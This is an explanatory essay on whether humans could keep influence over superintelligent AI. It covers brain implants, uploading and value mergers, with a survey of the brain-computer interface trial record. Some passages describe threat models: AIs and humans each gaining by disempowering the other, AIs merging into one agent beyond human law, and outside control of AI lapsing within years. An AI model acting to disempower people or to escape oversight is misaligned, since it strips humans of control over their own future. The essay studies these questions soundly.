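# Could humans become junior partners to AI by merging with it or changing their own values?

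## What would it mean to be a junior partner to AI?

As AI systems become more capable than people, people may lose influence over what happens, even if nobody tries to take it from them. Some writers have proposed that humans could keep some of that influence by joining their brains to AI hardware or software, or by changing their own preferences so that AI systems can read them, trust them and bargain with them. Both proposals aim to make humans junior partners, whose goals count in joint decisions with a more powerful party but carry less weight.

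In a hypothetical case, an AI system far more capable than humans runs most of the investment, construction and research in the region where Ana lives. Its operators offer her a permanent, guaranteed 5% say in what the system does. In return, she would get an implant that connects her brain to the system and undergo a treatment that changes some of what she wants, so that the system can predict how she will act.

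Five percent could mean that she can spend a twentieth of the system's resources as she likes, that she settles one decision in twenty, or that the system pursues a single blended goal in which her wishes have a multiplier of 0.05. From here on, "weight" is used in the last sense.

A person has at least some say if her own goals affect the system's decisions. The test is to replace her goals with someone else's, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system ever acts differently. If it never does, she has no say, however often it consults her.

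### Owners, pensioners, pets and tools

Owners pass this test easily. Econlib (2016) published an exchange about the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of a world run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains, in which biological humans could for a while own most of the wealth and decide how to spend the surplus. According to the reply to Hanson, this would be nothing to mourn, since nobody feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars. An owner sets the goals and leaves the work to others, an equal has as much say as the AI, and a junior partner has less say and cannot overrule the AI when they disagree.

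It is less clear whether a retired dependant counts as a junior partner. Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values*, compares the era of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly hope that the locals obey the law and respect property. Their "retirement income" lets them watch in comfort, but they decide very little beyond how to spend their own money. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, also foresaw a long retirement for humanity, but his retirees have more power. They keep the vote and deny it to robots, set the taxes that robot companies pay, and write human law into the companies' software. As long as the software keeps the companies within that law, these retirees are closer to owners.

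By the end of that decade Moravec was less sure of the arrangement. A review of his later book *Robot* in The Futurist (1999) reported the suggestion that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. An owner may care a great deal about a dog's welfare, but the owner decides what that welfare consists of and takes the dog to the vet even if it doesn't want to go. The same goes for a human whom an AI looks after according to its own idea of human good.

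People can also be useful without having any say. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, a piece on the writer Gregory Stock's book about AI, argues that a future AI would have no need to get rid of humans because they serve it so well. That might keep people alive, but it would make them tools, because the AI would need their work and could ignore their wishes.

People could give AI orders all day and still fail the test for junior partnership. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described the best future one could ask for, in which people who stay unaltered might receive "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

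Ana's case is more complicated because the offer changes her goals. If the treatment left her wanting exactly what the system would have done anyway, she would be content with every decision even though she had influenced none of them. So when she decides whether to sign, the goals to test are the ones she holds before the treatment.

She may also struggle to use the influence she gets. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that if AI becomes superintelligent, people will find it difficult to give it sensible instructions, whether or not it wants to obey. Ana can't have a view on options she has no concepts for. Her 5% might have to apply to effects she does understand, such as whether the river by her house still has fish.

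### Goals, gambles and utility functions

Suppose Ana does care about that river and wants it to run wild again for its own sake. This is a final goal. She also wants money to pay the lawyers who are fighting a dam, which is an instrumental goal. If she learned that the lawyers were useless, she would stop wanting the money for them but would still want the river to run wild just as much. New information changes instrumental goals all the time. Self-modification of values is a more drastic change, in which a person deliberately alters what they want for its own sake.

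A preference is a ranking. Ana, for example, prefers a restored river to the river as it is, and the river as it is to a dammed one. A ranking alone can't guide her when the outcome is uncertain, because it leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Economists and AI theorists therefore often describe an agent by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

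Suppose Ana's utility is 100 for the restored river, 60 for the river as it is, and 0 for the dammed river. Someone offers her a political deal with a 70% chance of restoration and a 30% chance of the dam. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, which is more than the 60 she gets by leaving the river as it is, so she takes the deal. At even odds, the deal is worth 50 and she refuses. Her utility of 60 for the river as it is means that she is indifferent between keeping it that way and a gamble with a 60% chance of restoration and a 40% chance of the dam.

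The scale is arbitrary. If we double all three numbers and add ten, Ana still makes the same choices. The first deal then scores 150, and the river as it is scores 130.

By the same arithmetic, a weight of 0.05 can change a decision. Suppose the system's own scores are 80 for building the dam on Ana's river and 78 for building it elsewhere, while Ana's are 0 and 60. Without her weight, the system would dam her river. With it, the dam on her river scores 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76 and the dam elsewhere scores 0.95 × 78 + 0.05 × 60 = 77.1, so the system builds elsewhere and Ana passes the test. Had the system rated the other site at 70, that site's total would have been 69.5 and she would have lost. With these numbers, she prevails only if the system rates the other site no more than about three points below her river. A 5% weight therefore decides near-ties rather than 5% of all decisions.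 How much it helps her depends on how often near-ties occur and on how her scores and the system's are put on a common scale.

Real people don't have utility functions, and their choices are often inconsistent. Large neural networks may not have well-defined utility functions either. The theory of merging goals still mostly assumes that both people and AIs have them.

### Two things called merging

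People use "the merge" very loosely. Strad, a newcomer to the subject writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts laptops, phones and chatbots as its early stages because people who have them are already noticeably different from people who don't. Strad then asks whether a connection to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it. The term covers two quite different ideas, and only one of them involves connecting people to AI.

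Brain-machine merging joins a human brain to AI hardware or software through an implant, gradual replacement or uploading (running a functional copy of a particular brain on a computer). In a value merger, which requires no physical connection, two agents replace their separate goals with one combined goal, and either both of them or a single successor pursues it.

Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) contains an early description of value merger. Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when employees and managers don't do quite what the owners want. Two AIs could avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average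 of their utility functions, checking during construction that it does so, and then handing it all their information and assets. Dai thinks this check would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

Dai suggests that minds that can't merge this way but can alter themselves could each rewrite their own goals to the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. This would be both value merger and self-modification, but either can happen without the other. Ana could hand her assets to a successor built partly around her goals while her own values stayed the same, which would be value merger without self-modification. She could also change her own values without involving anyone else's goals.

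Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an artificial general intelligence might be driven to change its utility function, which defines its goals, in order to cooperate and bargain better. Although the changed agent would no longer pursue quite the same goals, the change makes sense if it secures a deal so much better that even the original goals are better served.

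Brain-machine merging can also happen without self-modification or a value merger. A paralysed person who uses an implant to move a cursor has connected their brain to a computer without changing their goals. Closer connections might change goals, though. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec expected that people who had moved their minds into computers would merge selected memories with one another and share skills, attitudes and personalities. In the long run they would remember mostly other people's experiences, and "larger, communal egos" would replace individuals. Their values would mix too, but gradually, without anyone agreeing on how much weight each person's values should get. Ana's offer combines brain-machine merging (the implant), self-modification (the treatment) and a value merger (the 5%). She could ask for the value merger without the other two.

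She could also decline to merge anything and trade instead. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts and hold property, much as companies do. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, although both would lose heavily from the conflict. Contracts would give both sides something to lose. A trader keeps all their own goals but gets only what they can trade for, while a partner with a fixed weight keeps a say even after they have nothing left that the AI needs.

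### From symbiosis to absorption

The idea of a partnership between people and computers is older than most of the technology, and at first the computer was the junior partner. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) modeled the partnership on the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, two unlike organisms that cannot live without each other. Licklider had recorded the hours of his own technical work and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, which meant finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He proposed that machines could do this preparation, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

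Licklider did not expect this partnership to last. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", but machines would probably outdo the brain eventually at most of what it does. Until then, people might have fifteen years to use the partnership, or ten, or five hundred. Licklider also noticed a less flattering arrangement in the large automated systems of the day, where the remaining operators mostly did jobs that had proved infeasible to automate, and so helped the machines more than the machines helped them.

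By 1993 the question had become how people could keep up with machines. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. As an alternative to building such a machine from scratch, Vinge proposed "Intelligence Amplification", which meant improving networks and interfaces until the human user, or the human-computer team, counted as superhuman. This looked easier because it starts with humans, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Vinge had hoped it would also be safer, but ended up sure only that it added options. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

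Vinge also recalled the statistician I. J. Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. Proposals for junior partnership try to give the stronger party a reason to follow it, by having the human contribute either added ability or goals that an AI can rely on.

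In Moravec's scheme, anyone who wanted to grow far beyond human limits would have to give up legal standing as a human, and with it the vote, the subsidised income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment and complete freedom in space, among former companies and former humans who might absorb them. Moravec thought some would negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, like students meeting company recruiters, or like Faust. This is close to Ana's offer, but it is also a warning about it, because those who convert give up the political power that people who stay human keep, and then have to live among bigger minds.

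Licklider cited a program that proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students. As of late 2026, AI systems have settled famous math problems that had been open for decades, and they often complete software projects that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Some writers now want people to give up control on purpose. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest essay for the research group Forethought, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and change their own values as a result. If anything like that happens, people who want a say in those decisions will need some basis for it other than being in charge.

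### Where partnership sits among the alternatives

The philosopher David Chalmers lists four options for humans in a world with superintelligent AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means living with little or no contact with the machines. Inferiority means sharing a world with them as lesser beings. Chalmers thinks this may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and it could make human lives feel insignificant. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, with the aim of being the machines' peers. They would do this by enhancing their brains, or by uploading their minds and then enhancing the upload.

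Junior partnership falls somewhere between inferiority and integration on Chalmers's list. It doesn't fit neatly because the list mostly sorts outcomes by how capable people are, while partnership depends on whose goals count. Even with her implant, Ana thinks far more slowly than the system, which makes her inferior in Chalmers's sense, but her enforceable 5% lets her change what the system does. An upload that thought as fast as the machines would count as integrated, yet it could still have no influence if other minds had already decided everything among themselves.

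Whether anyone needs such a deal depends partly on whether Chalmers or Hanson is right. Chalmers worries that if an AI's values are merely neutral about something humans care about, the world will in the long run stop conforming to it. Hanson's reply, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, calls this an unhealthy obsession with the values of foreigners. People already live among strangers who want different things, and Hanson thinks a shared law that keeps the peace matters more than agreement on values. If so, a pensioner with secure property has little reason to let anyone alter her preferences. But Hanson's pensioners are safe because the robots need the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Dai suspects that any society of AIs would voluntarily merge into a single agent, which would no longer need the law for that purpose. The law would then protect people only if the merged agent's goals gave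 it a reason to, so having some weight in those goals would protect people far more than legal ownership of property.

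## How far could implants and uploading join people to AI?

Ana's offer includes an implant, and several prominent people in the technology business expect that most of humanity will eventually want one. They give different reasons, some of which require a far more ambitious device than others.

### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces, devices that record from or stimulate the brain and exchange signals with a computer. He argues that people and AI could live in symbiosis if they could exchange information fast enough. People take in a lot of information through their eyes but put out very little by speaking or typing. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, Musk put a person's average output over a whole day at less than one bit per second, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.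 He said that for a fast AI, communicating with a person would be like talking to a tree. With a faster link, he thinks, people could convey their wishes quickly enough to keep steering the AI. Musk has a financial interest in both brain implants and AI, since he also founded the AI company xAI.

Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, makes the same complaint about keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet contrasts constraining AI from outside with linking human values and intentions directly to it, and expects outside control to work for only a few more years. Separately from the argument about speed, Pugnet hopes that AI could learn human values from brain recordings.

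The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more interested in expanding the brain than in speeding up its connection to computers. He describes the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a hierarchy whose lower levels recognize simple patterns, such as the crossbar of a letter A, while the top levels handle things like irony. He thinks the neocortex added levels at the top as it grew in our ancestors, and that this led to language and art. Kurzweil has forecast that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect those top levels to artificial neocortex in the cloud, where its size won't be limited by the skull. AI would then be part of the person doing the thinking. Kurzweil has long worked at Google, and he recently became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to put nanoparticles in people's brains, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon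 Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026).

"The Merge", a 2017 essay by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, argued that the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. Altman thought it could continue through electrodes, or through people becoming close friends with a chatbot. His main argument was that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it would be better to have a single team whose members care about one another. But a physical connection doesn't stop two parties from both wanting dominance. Altman's argument is therefore a case for merging values, and it supports brain implants only if they change what people want. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain interfaces that don't require implants, and OpenAI has invested in it.

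Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* argued that merging is the most natural way to reach a superintelligent future in which humans still have real agency and aren't pets. Buterin imagines a person and an AI exchanging signals in milliseconds instead of seconds. With human feedback at every step of a decision, people would have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, so it would be less likely to do something nobody wanted. Uploading would come later. Buterin's commercial interest lies mostly in blockchains and cryptography, which the essay also recommends, because his fortune comes from Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network he co-founded.

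### How an interface works

Neurons signal by firing electrical pulses about a thousandth of a second long, which a nearby electrode can detect. Electrodes inside the brain tissue can pick out single neurons, but a surgeon has to open the skull to place them. Electrodes on the brain's surface record the combined activity of many thousands of neurons, and sensors outside the skull record an even blurrier mixture. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* notes that signals from electrodes inside the brain tissue also drift, so engineers often have to recalibrate the software.

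*Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) describes how a surgeon fits Neuralink's implant into the skull and a robot inserts flexible threads into the brain. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes and sit in the motor cortex, the region that plans movement, which stays active in many people who can no longer control their bodies.

The raw signals mean nothing until software decodes them. To train a simple decoder, an engineer asks the user to watch a cursor move and to try to move their hand along with it. The software counts the pulses on each electrode in short time slots and fits a formula of this kind:

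cursor velocity = W × (pulse counts) + b

Here W is a table of weights, one for each electrode and direction, and b is a constant. Suppose one electrode records 40 pulses a second when the user tries to move the cursor right and 10 when they try to move it left. Fitting gives that electrode a positive weight for rightward movement. An electrode that records the same rate in both cases gets a weight near zero. After a few minutes of training, the user starts controlling the cursor, sees where it goes and adjusts, much as people get used to an unfamiliar mouse.

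Speech decoders work on the same principle but have more components. As the user tries to say a sentence, a neural network converts the recorded brain activity into probabilities for each sound of English, many times a second. A language model then finds the most likely sentence that fits those sounds. The language model makes the result much more accurate, but some words appear on the screen because they are common in English.

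### Why reading is ahead of writing

The device can also send signals into the brain by passing small pulses of current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. This works within limits. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, a man with paralysis used his implant to control a robotic arm, and sensors on the robot's fingers triggered stimulation in the part of his brain that registers touch. He finished grasping tasks in about half the time he needed without this artificial touch.

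*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews the longest record of this kind of stimulation. Five people had such implants for two to ten years and received more than 170 million pulses. Fifty-three times, a sensation continued after the current stopped, once for nine and a half minutes, but none of these sensations hurt or needed treatment. The current needed to produce a sensation rose gradually over the years. The stimulation was given in short, supervised sessions, so these results don't establish what current is safe for a device that runs all day.

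Putting a thought into someone's head would be much harder than making them feel a tap on the finger. Engineers who read movement signals from the brain have two advantages that they lose when they try to write signals into it. First, huge numbers of motor neurons carry information about the same intended movement, so a sample of a few hundred is enough to guess it. Second, the engineers know the right answer during training, because they told the user what to attempt. To put the idea that a dam would flood the north bank directly into Ana's head, the AI would have to know which of her neurons take part in that idea, and these differ from person to person. It would then have to fire those neurons in the right order without firing their neighbours, but an electrode excites whatever lies within reach of the current, including fibres that lead elsewhere.

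The closest anyone has come to joining people to AI with an implant is probably a memory experiment that Robert Hampson and colleagues published in 2018. They recorded from the hippocampus, which helps form memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They used each patient's recordings to model the firing patterns that accompany successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns while the patient tried to remember images. Performance rose by roughly a third. The stimulation strengthened memories that the patients were forming themselves but added no new content.

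So Ana could use an implant to tell the system her choice between two dam sites, but the system would have to explain the sites to her through her eyes and ears. Musk's symbiosis mainly needs signals to travel from the brain to the machine, but Kurzweil's extra neocortex needs them to travel both ways, with far more precision than any electrode can provide.

### What the human trials have shown

Very few people have had these implants. Xing and colleagues cite a count of 67 people in 28 long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink has since added considerably to that total, with 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* records that seven of them had surgery at one London hospital in the last three months of 2025. By November 2026 the company counted more than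 thirty. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. Silverman cautions that the FDA's permission to run the trial does not amount to approval of the implant.

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, eight years after an accident left him paralyzed from the neck down. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance, reports that he had used a computer with a stick in his mouth and could now move a cursor by thinking and play chess and video games. Within weeks, some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain, leaving fewer working electrodes. According to Newsio (2024), the company considered removing the device but instead changed the recording algorithm and the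 interface. Arbaugh later reached 8 bits per second in Neuralink's cursor test, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse.

The test shows a grid of squares, and the user has to hit whichever one lights up. The score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (hits − misses) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares each net hit earns about 9.8 bits, so a score of 8 means roughly 49 net hits a minute.

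Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, can be placed without opening the skull. It is a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes, which a doctor threads up through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. The signal is weaker because the electrodes record through the wall of the vein. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports usable signals up to an average of 233 cycles per second, stable over a year. That range is too low to capture the pulses of individual neurons but enough to detect that someone is trying to move. The first two users typed between 14 and 20 characters a minute by aiming with their eyes and clicking with the implant.

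Ten people have received the first version of the Stentrode, and one of them has used it for more than five years. Doctors followed four recipients for a year, and scans showed no blocked veins and almost no movement of the electrodes. The second version replaces an external cable with a wireless link. Synchron paused enrollment in its trial of this version on November 12, 2026, because of a fault in the lead connecting the electrodes to the electronics inside the body. The company has found no danger to patients so far, and the FDA did not order the pause.

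Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film that sits on the brain's surface and has 1,024 electrodes, as many as Neuralink's implant. In 2025 the FDA cleared the film for use for up to 30 days. By then, surgeons had tried it in a few dozen people, most of whom were having brain surgery anyway. Xing and colleagues found that published reports on surface arrays of this size cover only short periods in the operating theatre, so the film can't yet be considered equivalent to Neuralink's implant.

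Academic groups have achieved the fastest communication with brain implants. At Stanford, a participant in the BrainGate trials typed 90 characters a minute in 2021 by imagining handwriting. In 2023, a University of California, San Francisco team used an array on the brain's surface to decode attempted speech at 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, received four small arrays at the University of California, Davis. In the first published results, he spoke at about 32 words a minute with 97.5% of words correct. In a later account covering more than 4,800 hours of use at home, he spoke at about 56 words a minute. According to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026), he can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch. In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first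 user of its fully implanted speech device had chatted with her grandchildren on the phone, in words she chose herself.

BrainGate's safety record is the most informative because it is long. Over a combined 12,203 days of follow-up in 14 people, doctors counted 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. Each person had, on average, about two events per year and a serious one every five and a half years. Just over half of the 68 events were skin irritation and similar changes around the incision or the plug that passed through the scalp. A fully implanted device has no such plug, but it still requires surgery. For electrodes on the brain's surface, the review *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives an infection risk of 1–3% and a risk of symptomatic bleeding of up to 4%.

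Those risks look quite different to someone who can't speak. A Dutch woman with ALS used a surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped using it when she could no longer control it reliably, though nobody found a technical fault. Ana can already talk and type, and today's implants would require a hole in her skull and make her slower at both.

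### Interfaces without surgery

Merge Labs and Subsense want to reach people like Ana. Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors. It said it would use molecules instead of electrodes to connect with neurons, and ultrasound to carry the signals, without putting hardware into brain tissue. It described this as a long research programme and had no working device or human results to show.

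Subsense has a more specific plan, in which a user would inhale nanoparticles like an allergy spray. The particles would travel into the brain, and a cap with magnetic coils would use them to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic reports that at the September event where Kurzweil joined, the company showed a non-working mock-up of the cap. Its experiments so far have been on parts of the technology and on mice. Subsense has raised $27 million and hopes to sell to patients first and consumers later.

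Ultrasound is further along as a way of reading the brain. When neurons work harder, more blood flows to them, and ultrasound can track that flow. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues for ultrasound on the grounds that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while thoughts are spread all over it. Aleph sells ultrasound technology, but if anything its figure overstates what electrodes can capture. If each one picked up two neurons, a thousand of them would cover about 0.000002% of the brain's 86 billion. In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. The image shows anatomy, whereas decoding thoughts would require tracking changes in blood flow from moment to moment. Blood flow also takes seconds to respond to neurons, which makes it a poor fit for Buterin's millisecond loop.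 Investors are still interested. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October for an ultrasound reader that requires no surgery.

### Ten bits per second

The Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister suggest in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people are held back mostly by their own slowness, whereas all these companies assume that the connection is the problem. They estimated how much information human behaviour carries across many activities. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in the pattern at nearly 12 bits per second, and expert players of the video game StarCraft reach around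 10. The senses gather roughly a billion bits per second.

With the same conversion, in which twelve words a minute make one bit per second, the trial results look like this:

| User and task | Reported speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Synchron's first two users, eye-tracking and clicks | 14–20 characters a minute | 0.2–0.3 |
| Stanford participant, imagined handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
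| Harrell, speech, first published results | 32 words a minute | 2.7 |
| Harrell, speech, later home use | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| San Francisco participant, speech | 78 words a minute, many errors | below 6.5 |
| Arbaugh, cursor test | 8 bits per second | 8 |
| Very fast typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 words a minute | 13 |

The cursor score uses a different formula from the rest, so the comparison is rough, but the best implants have nearly caught up with healthy hands and none has passed them by much. Zheng and Meister expect that none will. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of electrodes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the related point about input that the eye already delivers millions of bits per second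 to the brain, and the slow part is making sense of them.

This is a serious problem for Musk's usual argument, which blames the low output rate on our thumbs. Speaking, typing and solving puzzles use different muscles but reach similar rates, which suggests that the limit is how fast people decide what to do next. If so, an implant with more bandwidth would not raise the output rate.

The estimate covers only what people do on purpose, one thing at a time, so it doesn't rule out every kind of useful link. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have objected that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second when it keeps a body balanced on rough ground. An implant might also pick up reactions that never reach behaviour, such as Ana's brief alarm at one of the AI's plans before she has worked out what is wrong with it. Kurzweil proposes changing the part of the brain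 that makes decisions, so an estimate based on present brains doesn't refute him, although nobody knows how to build what he describes.

How much bandwidth Ana needs also depends on what she uses it for. She can choose between two dam sites with a single bit. At 10 bits per second, she can send the system about 576,000 bits in 16 waking hours if she does nothing else. If the system makes a billion yes-or-no decisions in that time, she could settle fewer than one in 1,700 of them, or about one in 170 with an implant ten times as fast. She would do much better to describe what she wants once, carefully, and have the system give that description weight in everything it does. Even at 10 bits per second, she could send a long document about a river in a few days. A value merger is limited mainly by whether Ana can say what she wants and whether the system will follow it, and neither depends much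 on bandwidth.

### Uploading

Uploading is meant to remove the speed limit by moving the whole person onto a computer. The first of its four steps, scanning, would kill a person who was still alive. At present, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few hundred-thousandths of a millimetre thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. In the second step, mapping, software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

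A diagram does nothing by itself, so modellers then give every neuron an equation. A common choice is

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

where V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting level, I the input from other neurons and τ a constant that sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Running the model means computing all these equations together, with a real or simulated body to supply the senses and carry out the movements.

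Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm by 1986. The largest complete map of an adult animal's nervous system published by the end of 2025 covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which contain about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. Researchers have mapped only fragments of larger brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The images of a similar fragment of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole human brain is more than a million times that size, so its images would fill well over a million petabytes.

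In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built the best-known running model of a whole fly brain by applying the simple kind of equation above to more than 100,000 mapped neurons. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on live flies confirmed most of their predictions. This strongly supported the idea that wiring explains behaviour, but the model treats nearly all neurons as identical, leaves out hormones and doesn't learn. Uploading Ana would require capturing her memories, which probably depend on the strength of individual synapses and on chemistry that an electron microscope records poorly or not at all.

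Computing power is less of an obstacle to uploading than it sounds. In 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a detailed simulation of a mouse cortex with about nine million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. They based its wiring on statistics about mice in general, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse. A simulation built the same way from human statistics could lack all of Ana's opinions about the river, however large it was.

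### A race against AI

A brain-machine merger has to arrive in time to matter. Pugnet believes people can set the terms only until AI grows too powerful to steer, and then lose their say for good. At its past rate of progress, neurotechnology will miss any such deadline by decades. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists can record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Human implants have improved at a similar rate, from 96 electrodes in the first BrainGate participant in 2004 to 1,024 in Arbaugh in 2024, or one doubling about every six years. At Stevenson and Kording's rate, going from a thousand recorded neurons to a million would take more than seventy years.

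AI has moved much faster. The research group METR found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At those rates, AI goes through a dozen doublings while neurotechnology goes through one, though the comparison is rough because one rate measures tasks and the other neurons.

One reply is that AI will develop the neurotechnology too. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. This looks plausible for some parts of the work. Correcting the software's errors in one fly connectome took about 33 years of human labour, and the same effort per neuron for a human brain would take about twenty million years. That is far too much to do by hand, but AI could take over this kind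 of visual checking. AI has also already improved decoders, and could help design electrodes that do less damage.

Healing and ageing are harder to speed up. University of Michigan Health, whose surgeons implanted the first Paradromics speech device, will follow that participant for six years. If a fifteen-year project includes six years of watching patients, and AI makes the other nine years of work ten times faster, the project still takes almost seven years. Regulators could accept a shorter follow-up, and some trials do report after twelve months, but a trial that short would miss a lead that fails in its third year. Xing and colleagues also point out that a year's data on four people can't show how the wall of a vein responds to a Stentrode later on, or whether doctors could still remove it.

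Even if AI speeds everything up, the AI that designs the implants will by then be better at neuroscience than any human. People could merge with AI this way only after such a system existed, and people like Ana would be accepting brain implants from the AI they were trying to bargain with.

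## Would the human part of a hybrid still decide anything?

Suppose Ana gets her implant anyway, and it works far better than anything surgeons can fit today. She and the AI now form a hybrid and make each decision together. Her brain is by far the slowest part of the hybrid, so as AI gets faster, the hybrid becomes slower relative to an AI working alone. If the AI needs one second for its share of a decision and Ana needs ten for hers, the hybrid takes eleven seconds, while a rival AI without a human takes one. If engineers then make both AIs ten times faster, the hybrid takes 10.1 seconds and the rival takes 0.1, so the hybrid goes from taking 11 times as long as its rival to taking 101 times as long.

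### Why competition might remove the brain

An operator without competitors could tolerate the delay, but few will lack competitors if Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* is right that companies and governments will keep building smarter machines to beat their opponents, "whether human or cyborg". This doesn't require a sudden leap in AI. *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023) expects AI to spread gradually, much as electricity did, and to separate people from mental work as the first industrial revolution separated them from physical work. It expects people to become obsolete unless something constrains the process.

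In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that brain-computer interfaces would lead to superintelligence, partly for medical reasons. He cited the usual risks of surgery and a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a control group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. Healthy people would accept such risks only for a large gain, and Bostrom thought they could get most of the benefits by using an ordinary computer.

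Bostrom's other objection would hold even if the surgery were safe. The bottleneck is making sense of data, which occupies most of the brain, so speeding up thinking would require an artificial replacement for nearly the whole brain. Anyone who could build that would already have human-level AI and could run it on a computer outside the body.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more recent version of the argument in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses. A cyborg horse that could keep up with a racing car may be possible, but nobody could have built one before the car or at about the same time, even with a twenty-year head start. They add that if a person with an implant could run ten computers at once, an AI could run a million, ten thousand times faster.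 They still want people to enhance themselves, because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger, but they don't think enhancement can replace a halt to AI research.

The comparison works well for speed, but not for choosing a destination. People kept horses for their speed and strength, while the rider decided where to go and still did after buying a Model T.

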